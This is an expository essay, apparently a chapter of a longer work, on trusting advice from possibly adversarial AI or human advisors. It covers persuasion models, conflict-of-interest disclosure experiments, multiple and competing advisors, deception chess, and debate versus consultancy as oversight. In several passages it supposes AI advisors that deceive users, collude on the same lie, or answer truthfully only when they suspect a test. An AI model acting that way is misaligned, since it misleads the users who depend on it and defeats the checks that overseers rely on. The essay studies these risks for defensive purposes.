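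*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) shows that a user can gain from a less credible source. In its main example, a country's leader wants a firm to invest as much as possible. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm's profits are as follows.

| Investment | Good economy | Bad economy |
|---|---|---|
| Large (2) | 1 | −1 |
| Small (1) | 3/4 | −1/4 |
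| None (0) | 0 | 0 |

The firm makes the large investment if it thinks the economy has at least a 75 per cent chance of being good, and invests nothing if it puts that chance below 25 per cent. Without information, it makes the small investment and earns 1/4 on average.

The leader commissions a report from the central bank and publicly announces how the bank will prepare it. The bank's credibility is the probability that it publishes the report as announced. Otherwise, the leader secretly chooses the report's contents.

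With full credibility, the leader's best choice is a vague report, which is "good" three times in four if the economy is good and one time in four if it is bad. A "good" report is then just convincing enough for the firm to make the large investment, and a "bad" one is just mild enough for it to make the small investment. The firm invests 1.5 on average but still earns only 1/4, so it gains nothing from the report.

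If credibility falls to 2/3, the same report no longer works. The leader would say "good" whenever it interfered, so after hearing "good" the firm would think the economy only 62.5 per cent likely to be good. The leader therefore commissions a report that always states the truth unless the leader interferes. After "good", the firm now puts the chance of a good economy at exactly 75 per cent. After "bad", it knows the economy is bad and invests nothing. The firm's average profit rises to 1/3. Lipnowski and colleagues call this effect productive mistrust.

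The figures for 0.75 and 0.70 in the next table are new calculations from the same model.

| Credibility | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm gains from doubt only when credibility is between 2/3 and 3/4. Above that range, the leader can offset its own interference with a slightly more accurate report and leave the firm no better off. Below that range, even a truthful report can't justify the large investment, so the leader gives up on informing the firm. Anyone who kept users in doubt for this reason would have to keep credibility within a narrow range without being sure where that range was.

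Doubt can also make the leader's report less informative. An earlier draft, Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2019), adds a very large investment that the firm would make only if it were certain that the economy was good. A fully credible leader reveals the truth to get this investment. But if there is even a tiny chance of interference, the firm can never be certain, so the leader goes back to the vague report. The leader's payoff drops from 5 to 3/4 (on a different scale from the table above).

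Credibility in this model differs from α. A fully credible bank still publishes a report that the leader designed for its own purposes, whereas an honest advisor would tell the firm the truth and raise the firm's average profit to 1/2. The leader also improves the report only because it needs the firm to act on it. An adversarial advisor does not want the user to make any good decision, so it has no reason to respond to the user's doubt by commissioning a better report.

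### How much a known partisan reveals

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, calculate the most a user could gain by continuing to listen after she learns that her advisor is partisan. Their advisor knows the answers to n yes-or-no questions, and the user scores a point for each one she gets right. The advisor wants her to say "yes" as often as possible. Like the leader, it announces in advance how its messages will depend on the truth, and it keeps to the announcement.

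With one question, the user gains nothing. Suppose the right answer is yes 40 per cent of the time, so she would be right 60 per cent of the time by always saying no. The advisor can recommend "yes" every time the right answer is yes, and two-thirds of the time when it is no. Its "yes" is then right half the time, which is just enough for her to follow it. She now says yes 80 per cent of the time, which serves the advisor's goal, but she is still right 60 per cent of the time.

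The same is true of any number of independent questions. But if the answers are related, a message that changes her mind about one question also affects her beliefs about others, so the advisor may have to reveal more than it wants to. In an example with six questions, she gets an average of 3.1 right without the advisor and 3.9 with it. One of the advisor's messages leaves her certain about four answers and evenly divided on the other two.

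The upper limit comes from adding the user's score to the number of times she says "yes". This sum is at most 1 for a question whose true answer is no, and at most 2 for one whose true answer is yes. In the example, 2.9 of the six true answers are yes on average, so the sum over all six questions averages at most 6 + 2.9 = 8.9. The advisor can get her to say yes 5 times on average, so her average score is then at most 3.9.

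For other sets of questions, Yachbes and Tardos consider a simple strategy that is always open to the advisor. It draws a second set of answers at random from the possible ones and tells her that the truth is one of the two sets, without saying which. She then says yes wherever either set does. The advisor's best strategy must earn it at least as much as this one, which limits what is left for her. If she would get R₀ answers right alone, she can get at most

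(n + R₀)/2

right with the advisor. In other words, the advisor can remove at most half of the mistakes she would otherwise make. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 right by herself can't expect more than 8. Her score can never rise by more than half, and in the six-question example it rises by about 26 per cent. The best possible limit lies somewhere between those figures.

She can gain at most this much, and the advisor may give her much less. The limit is lower if the questions are almost independent. For example, if the true pattern of answers is a mixture that behaves like independent questions 95 per cent of the time, she gains at most 5 points per 100 questions. The calculation also assumes that an advisor with several equally good strategies uses the one that is best for her. An advisor that can't bind itself to a rule is even less credible.

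### Experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest

These models assume that a user who learns about a bias knows how to correct for it. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this assumption with jars of coins. An advisor examined each jar closely and suggested its value. The user saw the jar for about 10 seconds from about 3 feet away and then made her own estimate. The experimenters paid users for accuracy.

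Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* describes three versions of the experiment. In the first, advisors also earned more when the user's estimate was accurate, and a note disclosed this to her. In the second, they earned more when her estimate was high, and she did not know this. In the third, they had the same incentive as in the second, but a note under the advisor's suggestion disclosed it. Participants estimated the values of six jars, which ranged from $10.01 to $27.06, and learned the true values only in the last three rounds.

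Users discounted the advice too little even when they knew it was biased, and disclosure could make the advice more biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a jar is worth $16. Without disclosure, the advisor suggests $20, and the user takes off $2 and guesses $18. With disclosure, the advisor suggests $24, and the user takes off $4 and guesses $20, so she is more sceptical but less accurate. Cain and colleagues concluded that disclosure in their experiment benefited the advisors rather than the people it was meant to protect, but they did not claim that it always does.

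Advisors who warn users of their bias may then give more biased advice for two reasons. They may exaggerate to make up for how much they expect users to discount the advice, and they may feel entitled to exaggerate because they gave a warning. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations in experiments. A program doesn't feel entitled to anything, but if developers trained it to get users to act, it could learn to exaggerate whenever its input showed that users had been warned.

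Cain's dissertation, which has the same title as the 2005 paper, explains why users correct too little. People find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In one study he describes, a date that people calculated from their own telephone numbers influenced their guesses about when Attila the Hun was defeated. People also tend to think of bias as deliberate corruption, so they underestimate it in an advisor who seems sincere. Disclosure can even increase trust, because an advisor who admits to a conflict of interest may seem unusually open.

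Other experiments have produced better results. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) argues that many of these experiments make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose, and that disclosed conflicts remain dangerous in medicine. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy) also used coin jars, but with advisors who had reputations to protect. It argues that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients.

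### Experiments on disclosing facts about an AI

Users may find it easier to act on a plain accuracy rate. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, asked 545 people to read transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was telling the truth in each of five transcripts, then saw an AI's guesses and could keep their own or switch. The researchers had chosen the transcripts so that the AI was right about one, two or three of the five, and they told only half the groups how accurate it was.

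| AI's accuracy | Switched to its guess: not told / told | Change in accuracy: not told / told | Final accuracy: not told / told |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% / 14% | −5 / +0.4 points | 26% / 25% |
| 40% | 24% / 17% | −2 / +2 points | 38% / 44% |
| 60% | 25% / 23% | +10 / +10 points | 48% / 46% |

Participants who knew nothing about the AI's accuracy expected it to be about 60 per cent, so disclosing the accuracy changed little when that was correct. When the AI was right only 20 per cent of the time, listening to it made people who didn't know this significantly less accurate. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that disclosure protects people from poor advisors.

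The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. With the worst advisor, the two groups ended up almost equally accurate, at 26 and 25 per cent. The accuracy of the group that didn't know what kind of advisor it had fell further only because it started higher. That initial difference was presumably chance, since both groups made their first guesses under the same conditions.

The rules also prevented participants from making full use of what they learned, because they could only keep their first guess or adopt the AI's. There were three contestants and the AI was right one time in five, so a participant who was allowed to choose at random between the two it did not name could have expected 40 per cent accuracy. An adversarial advisor would have adapted to this strategy, but this AI had already made its guesses.

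A label can do harm if users misunderstand what it implies. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,552 people, of whom 2,905 played five standard two-player games. ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for one of the players, who still received the winnings. In some versions, participants made one decision for when they faced a human and another for when they faced ChatGPT. In others, they made a single decision without knowing which they faced.

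When participants knew they were playing with ChatGPT, 62 per cent sent it money in a game that tested trust, compared with 74 per cent who sent money to a human. They also cooperated less with ChatGPT in two other games. On an index of how much their decisions benefited the players, they scored 0.65 with ChatGPT and 0.69 with a human. Participants who didn't know which they were playing with scored 0.71, which is not significantly different from the score with a human. These participants seem to have treated their partner as a person, although they expected other players to use ChatGPT often.

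The extra distrust was a mistake in some games but not in others. In the stag hunt, each player earns 8 if both cooperate, but a player who refuses while the other cooperates earns only 5. ChatGPT always cooperated, so anyone who refused to cooperate with it gave up 3. Yet 30 per cent refused when they knew their partner was ChatGPT, compared with 24 per cent when they knew it was a human. In the trust game, ChatGPT often kept most of what others sent, so people had good reason to be wary.

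Dvorak and colleagues conclude that transparency rules, such as those in the European Union's AI Act, need support from measures that increase public trust, such as rigorous independent testing. Their experiment involved partners rather than advisors, used an early version of ChatGPT, and gave participants no feedback between games that could have corrected their expectations. Users also learn much less from being told "this is an AI" than from being told "this advisor wants you to fail".

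### Planting wrong advice to keep users alert

An organisation could also occasionally give users wrong advice on purpose, so that they keep checking it. Companies do something similar when they send employees fake phishing emails. Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment offers some support for this approach. Users who had been fooled by a deceiver that waited before lying became much more likely to turn cautious before the next large decision.

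Suppose an AI recommends the wrong action in one case out of 100. A missed error costs the employee using the AI 50, and checking any recommendation costs her 1. Each check saves her only 0.5 on average, so she doesn't check. Her employer now plants errors in four of the other 99 cases and deducts 20 from her pay for each one she misses. A check is then worth 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 to her, which is more than it costs, so she checks every recommendation.

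She now spends 100 on checks to catch one real error. This is worthwhile only if a missed error does more than 100 of damage in total, as it might when most of the harm falls on a patient or a customer. The planted errors also make the AI look 95 per cent accurate when it is 99 per cent accurate. If the employer doesn't tell her that some errors are planted, she will trust honest advice less than she should.

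Finding errors that her employer planted may not prepare her for a deceptive advisor, which would look for errors she has not learned to notice. Bhattacharya and colleagues effectively planted wrong advice from their least accurate AI by choosing transcripts that it had got wrong, but they did not test whether this made people more careful with later advice.

### Consent, training and real use

A player in the chess experiment can agree to take part without knowing which advisor she will get, much as a patient in a drug trial agrees not to know whether she is taking a placebo. The experiment works only if she is unsure, but she knows the odds, she risks only a game of chess, and the organisers can tell her the truth afterwards.

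Keeping users unsure is harder to defend when they rely on the advice in real life. In the yes-or-no question with α at 0.7, only the users who have an adversarial advisor are worse off for not knowing. A supplier that knows which users these are can't excuse its silence by pointing out that the average user still benefits from the advice.

The strongest case for secrecy comes from situations like Li and Madarász's, where users as a group get better advice when nobody discloses biases. Users might agree to a rule against disclosure, but they would have to accept it before they knew which advisor they would get, and keep to it afterwards even though each of them could do better by secretly finding out. Agreeing to such a rule also doesn't mean agreeing to be lied to, as when a supplier calls a partisan advisor impartial.

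The supplier often doesn't know whether the advisor is honest or deceptive either. It can still publish the odds of each, or at least the test results from which users could estimate them. Withholding this information to keep users on their guard is worse than telling them how much caution the advisor deserves, because some users will be too cautious and others not cautious enough.

Suppliers still have responsibilities after disclosure, however. Cain and colleagues point out that disclosure can reduce an advisor's legal liability and delay more substantial reforms. If the supplier can remove a commission that biases its advisor but only warns users about it, they are left to correct for a bias that they did not create and, judging by the coin-jar experiment, are not good at correcting for.

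Planted wrong advice needs particular care outside training because, unlike in a simulation, someone might act on it. In a hospital, a doctor might follow it before anyone can correct it, and the patient has not agreed to that risk. The organisation would have to withdraw every planted error before it could affect treatment, which may be impossible in an emergency.

Training also has to match real use. Someone who practises with advisors that are honest only 40 per cent of the time correctly learns to ignore them on the yes-or-no question. If she also ignores a real advisor that is honest 95 per cent of the time, she will be right 60 per cent of the time instead of 95. Practising at several known values of α, with feedback after each decision, would teach her to adjust her trust to the odds instead of always being suspicious.

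## Consulting more than one advisor

A user who doubts her advisor can ask a second one, but that one may be deceptive too. When two advisors agree, they may both be telling the truth or both be telling the same lie. How strongly their agreement supports the advice depends on how likely each possibility is.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two advisors know the answer to a yes-or-no question. Each is honest with probability 0.6, independently of the other, and gives the wrong answer if it is adversarial. Both are honest with probability 0.36 and both are adversarial with probability 0.16, so they agree with probability 0.52. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69.

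When the two advisors disagree, each is equally likely to be the honest one. If the user picks one of them at random, she is right 0.36 + 0.24 = 60 per cent of the time overall, the same as if she had consulted only one advisor. The second opinion helps only if she has a better way to settle disagreements. If she answers correctly 60 per cent of the time by herself, she can use her own answer when they disagree and be right 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.6 = 65 per cent of the time. If she could look into each disagreement and work out who was right four times in five, she would be right 74 per cent of the time.

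The extra opinion also has to be credible enough to change her mind. Suppose she thinks her hospital's program is 80 per cent likely to be honest and a free one she found online is 60 per cent likely to be. When they disagree, the hospital's program is right 73 per cent of the time, and 64 per cent of the time even if her own answer matches the free one's. She should follow the hospital's program whatever the other recommends, so she gains nothing by also consulting the free one.

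Agreement between advisors is stronger evidence when there are many possible answers, because two liars are less likely to give the same wrong one. With ten possible answers, two adversarial advisors that choose wrong answers independently and at random will agree one time in nine. The probability that both advisors are adversarial and agree is therefore 0.16/9, or 0.018, so an answer they agree on is right about 95 per cent of the time (0.36/0.378). The table shows how often agreed answers are right under other assumptions.

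| The two advisors | Yes-or-no question | Ten possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent aims, liars choose separately at random | 69% | 95% |
| Independent aims, liars coordinate | 69% | 69% |
| Always the same aim, liars choose separately at random | 60% | 93% |
| Copies of one system that give the same answers | 60% | 60% |

With ten possible answers, whether the advisors would tell the same lie matters much more than whether they have the same aim. Adversarial advisors can give the same wrong answer without communicating, since one wrong answer is often more believable than the rest. If each adversarial advisor gives the most believable wrong answer half the time and otherwise picks at random from the other eight wrong answers, an answer the advisors agree on is right 89 per cent of the time.

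Adding advisors helps only if most of them are likely to be honest. On the yes-or-no question, a majority of three independent advisors is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of five 68 per cent, and a majority of 25 about 85 per cent. If each were honest with probability 0.4 instead, the majority of 25 would be right only 15 per cent of the time.

### What independence requires of AI systems

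Asking the same AI system again in a new conversation mainly catches mistakes that vary from one answer to the next. If training gave the system a deceptive aim, it has that aim in both conversations. Two products with different names may not be independent advisors either, since they may run on the same model. Even models from different companies may share a false belief or a bias, because they may have learned from the same texts or from each other's answers.

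Even when both advisors are honest, their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their mistakes are independent, they are right nearly 99 per cent of the time when they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, they are right only 90 per cent of the time when they agree, the same as either advisor alone.

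A user can look for shared mistakes by asking both systems questions whose answers she knows. On questions with ten options that both get wrong, independent random mistakes would match about one time in nine. If they match half the time, she should treat the systems' agreement as much weaker evidence. But this test won't show whether the systems would tell the same lies, because a deceptive system can answer truthfully when it suspects a test. She should also question the systems separately, since an adversarial one that sees the other's wrong answer can support it.

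Some evidence suggests that mixing models helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had panels of seven language models discuss claims about science and technology. They gave some members a true belief about the general topic and others a false one. After discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent on panels that drew on five models. On panels of copies of one model, it fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

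On the panels of copies, outnumbered members who were right gave up their answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6 per cent of the time. On the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the improvement may not be due entirely to the use of different models. Enlarging the panels from three members to seven made no significant difference.

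### Experts whose biases the user knows

Economists who study multiple advisors have mostly assumed that the advisors' biases are known. In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Vijay Krishna and John Morgan extended Crawford and Sobel's model to a user who consults two experts in turn. Both experts know the state exactly. If they are biased in the same direction, she learns no more from both than she could from the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, and not too strongly, she can learn more from both than from either.

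An expert who wants a lower action has reason to correct another who exaggerates upwards, but one who wants a higher action has little. This is easiest to see when experts can prove what they know. In the earlier example, an expert knew the state half the time, could prove it, and always wanted the highest possible action. A user who knew this lost 0.057 on average, because the expert hid low states. If she also consults an expert who has the same evidence but wants the lowest possible action, she learns everything they know, because one will reveal any known state above 0.5 and the other any known state below it. Her average loss falls to 0.042, all of it from occasions when neither expert knows the state.

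Marco Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows that experts can reveal everything they know, even if they cannot prove it, when a decision has more than one dimension. Suppose a city must decide how much to spend on roads and on schools. A road builder wants too much spent on roads but the right amount on schools, while a school supplier wants the reverse. The city should ask the road builder about schools and the supplier about roads. The road builder has no reason to lie about schools, because its answer cannot affect the roads budget. This works no matter how much each wants to overspend on its own field.

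Battaglini's method also works when the biases are less neatly separated, provided the two experts' biases do not lie along the same line. It fails if the experts collude, since the road builder could exaggerate the need for schools in return for a similar favour on roads. It also fails with an adversarial advisor, which does not want the city to get any part of the budget right.

### Advisors that compete

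Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when a user can do as well with several misaligned AI systems as with one that shares her aims. Their condition is that some weighted average of the systems' payoffs must come close to her own. In symbols,

u ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c,

where u is her payoff, U₁ to Uₖ are the systems' payoffs, the weights w are not negative and add up to 1, and c is a constant. The two sides may differ by at most ε for any action in any state of the world.

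Their example is a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by drug companies. For illustration, suppose drug A would do a patient 10 units of good and drug B would do 6. Each company's system values the patient's health but adds 5 for its own drug. Company A's system therefore values the drugs at 15 and 6, while company B's values them at 10 and 11 and would prefer the worse drug. The two systems' average values are 12.5 for drug A and 8.5 for drug B. Both averages exceed the true benefit by exactly 2.5, so the condition holds with ε = 0.

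The condition fails if the best choice may be no drug at all. Both systems then favour prescribing something, and competition between them cannot remove this shared bias. The average overrates either drug by 2.5 compared with doing nothing.

Collina and colleagues prove that when the condition holds, the user loses at most 2ε in any equilibrium compared with having a perfectly aligned advisor. To see why, suppose ε is zero and an aligned advisor could tell her the best action. Any supplier could switch its system to giving that advice. In equilibrium, no supplier gains by switching, so the weighted average of their payoffs wouldn't rise either. That average moves exactly with her payoff, so she wouldn't gain from the switch and must already be doing as well as she would with an aligned advisor.

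The proof requires the switch to have the same effect whichever supplier makes it. This is true when she can learn the best action from any one system and ignore the rest. A variant of the model drops this requirement by having her test all the systems and then sign up with only the best one.

Both versions assume that the user knows how each system will behave in conversation before she uses it, but the player in the chess experiment doesn't know this. The condition also fails if all the advisors are adversarial, because if each advisor's payoff falls when hers rises, no average of their payoffs can match hers. Collina and colleagues also describe a 2022 model by Gradwohl, Hahn, Hoefer and Smorodinsky, in which the user picks one of several advisors and each has some chance of sharing her aims exactly. The advisors don't know one another's aims, and competition can again force them to reveal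 everything.

The condition might hold by accident if developers all try to serve the user's interests but err in different ways. Collina and colleagues calculate how many systems would be enough. With ten possible actions, ten states and payoffs between 0 and 1, 415 systems are enough to be 95 per cent sure that the simple average of their payoffs is within 0.1 of the user's for every action in every state. This assumes that the developers' errors are independent and cancel out on average. The number may be far higher than necessary, but few markets have even ten separately trained systems.

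In their experiments, smaller numbers of advisors still gave some of the benefit. They used 100 versions of a prompt to ask a language model to rate a set of films, and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted average of the 100 versions had about 71 per cent less squared error than the best single version, but the simple average did worse than the best single version. They also simulated small markets with up to six advisors. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical limit, and in most cases it improved significantly when a second advisor entered.

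### A personal AI as the second opinion

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an advisor that knows its user may check its advice with an AI assistant. The advisor can predict what the assistant will recommend but not whether the user will ask it. Her decision is a weighted average of her own estimate and any recommendations she receives. The advisor wants that decision to be as close as possible to a target, which may or may not be what is best for her.

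The following figures are new calculations from Liu and Sinchaisri's formulas. Suppose an investor and her assistant both think she should invest 60, and her advisor wants her to invest 100. She gives the advisor's number the same weight as her own estimate, and the assistant's twice as much. She invests 100 whether she never consults the assistant or always does, because the advisor recommends 140 in the first case and 220 in the second.

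| How often she asks her assistant | Advisor recommends | She invests without asking | She invests after asking | Advisor's average squared miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 140 | 100 | – | 0 |
| Half the time | 156 | 108 | 84 | 160 |
| Two thirds of the time | 167 | 113 | 87 | 178 |
| Always | 220 | – | 100 | 0 |

The advisor misses its target by the most when she consults the assistant about two thirds of the time, because the advisor has to give the same recommendation whether or not she consults the assistant. If she gives the assistant more weight, the largest miss occurs at a higher rate of consultation.

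This loss is the advisor's, and the user shares it only if the advisor's target is right for her. If she should invest 100, her unpredictable habits make an honest advisor less useful, but if she should invest 60, they protect her slightly. In that case, her average squared error falls from 1,600 to about 1,420 when she asks two thirds of the time, and returns to 1,600 when she always asks.

A predictable second opinion therefore doesn't protect against an advisor that can exaggerate without limit. But in the model, the user never wonders why the advisor recommends 220 when she and her assistant think 60. A user who applied a trust region would cap the advisor's number. She could also use an assistant whose answers the advisor can't predict, since the advisor can offset only what it predicts.

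Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game with 69 participants on a university course. When participants saw recommendations from both an "enterprise AI" and a "personal AI", they weighted their own first estimate at 0.35, the enterprise AI at 0.37 and the personal AI at 0.28 in their final forecasts. Small obstacles discouraged many of them from getting a second opinion. They obtained the personal AI's advice in 51 per cent of rounds when they had to type a four-character code within ten seconds to see it, and in only 25 per cent when the code had ten characters.

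In some rounds, the enterprise AI's number was off by exactly as much as the personal AI's, but in the opposite direction. Participants' average error was 24.9 in those rounds, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise AI did not adjust its advice. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 15.4 points better to 4.5 points worse.

### Two games of deception chess

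In the first *Deception Chess* game, played in 2023, a player called Alex had three human advisors, one honest and two trying to make him lose. They discussed his moves in a group chat for about two and a half hours. The organiser estimated Alex's rating at 800 to 900 on the US scale, the advisors' at 1500 to 1600, and the computer opponent's at 1200 to 1300.

The liars began by suggesting good moves to win Alex's trust. At move 17, one of them suggested a pawn advance that became Alex's first big mistake, and the others hardly objected. At move 21, the honest advisor wanted to bring the queen to an active square. Aphyer, the other liar, also thought this was the best move, so he made up a warning that the queen might get trapped there. Alex believed him and played a quieter move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real and that the quieter move was best, so the lie saved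 Alex from a potentially losing blunder.

Alex won, but thought there was a 70 per cent chance that Aphyer was the honest advisor. He concentrated on judging the moves instead of the advisors, and found it much easier to recognise a good move than to think of one. He also gave a lot of weight to unanimous advice. If one of three advisors is certain to be honest, unanimous advice always includes that advisor's opinion, although it can be wrong, as at move 21. A majority vote would not have helped, because the two liars could outvote the honest advisor.

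At the estimated ratings, the standard formula gives Alex an average score of only 5 to 15 per cent without help, so his win suggests that the advice helped him. But the ratings were rough guesses, and the computer gave away material. Aphyer had planned to betray Alex late in the game and thought the betrayal would probably have succeeded if the opponent had held out for another 15 moves.

The second game had the opposite outcome. The player was new to chess and sometimes misread the notation his advisors used. He also didn't realise that two of the three were lying. Late in the game, with time running out, a liar told him to capture a rook. The honest advisor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but the player took the rook and soon lost. The advisors were so much more skilled than the player that they could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, and the honest one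 found it hard to justify his advice in general terms.

The organiser ran only these two games, and nobody played comparison games without advice. One win in two is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 99 per cent. The games show that a player can win without identifying the honest advisor and that time pressure can make good advice useless, but they don't show how often either happens.

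Questioning both advisors doesn't help much if the user asks them the wrong questions. In *AI debate*, an online exercise, a chess enthusiast wrote the messages of two imaginary AI advisors, and a reader questioned them about a position. The reader became 75 per cent confident in the deceptive advisor and chose its move, which turned a clear advantage into a clear disadvantage. He had asked the deceptive advisor about his doubts and accepted its answers. He never asked the honest advisor to respond to the main argument for the bad move, and concluded afterwards that he would have needed to ask it at least two more questions.

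### Debate and consultancy

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, hoping that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

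A judge who knows nothing about the question can't gain from such a consultant, because α is 1/2, and at that value an adversary can make a yes-or-no answer uninformative. In a debate between the right answer and a wrong one, the judge knows that one side is right, but real users have no such guarantee. If two independent advisors are each honest with probability 0.6, there is a 16 per cent chance that both are adversarial.

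Carro and colleagues recount that in the first experiments, short debates did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about a text they could not read in full. Debate did better in later comparisons with consultancy. Michael and colleagues (2023) had people judge questions about a text that only the debaters or the consultant could read. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges were less accurate with a consultant, and that many of their errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges agreed with a consultant more often as it became more capable. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that this made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, programming and logic. Judges were still more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but when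 they could see everything the debaters saw, they were not consistently more accurate with debate than on their own.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges on disputed factual claims. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1 per cent of the time. Language model judges did about as well by default, and reached 78.5 per cent when they had human-like personas that the debaters knew about.

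Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, changed the format so that no model had to defend an answer it did not believe. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a weaker one judged whether the solution was right. In the debates, a critic also examined the solution and could agree or disagree with it. The researchers scored judges on a scale from 0 to 100 that gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions. With three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no difference with the other two.

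The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed from one pair that did not benefit, the judge had done its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of those from consultancies, but in only 16 to 31 per cent of those with a critic. Further rounds of argument did not help beyond the critic's first message. On the programming problems, using a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap. None of the models was trying to deceive, so these results concern mistakes more than lies.

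In Carro and colleagues' experiment with people, Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant on ten scientific topics unfamiliar to most of the public. The 507 participants were split across five versions, and each judged one case. People who read a debate improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent accuracy, while those who questioned a consultant went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Even a debate that made people answer at random would have raised their accuracy to about 50 per cent. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, and with groups that small, a gap of 9 points in final accuracy would arise by chance about one time in four. Another group, who read a debate and then discussed it together, gives the finding some support. Reading the debate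 raised their accuracy from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent, although this was not statistically significant by itself. Discussing it did not improve their accuracy further. Combining separate judgements by vote worked better, and the best method, which gave confident judges more weight, was right 65.3 per cent of the time.

Language models were less reliable judges. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though this drop could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent.
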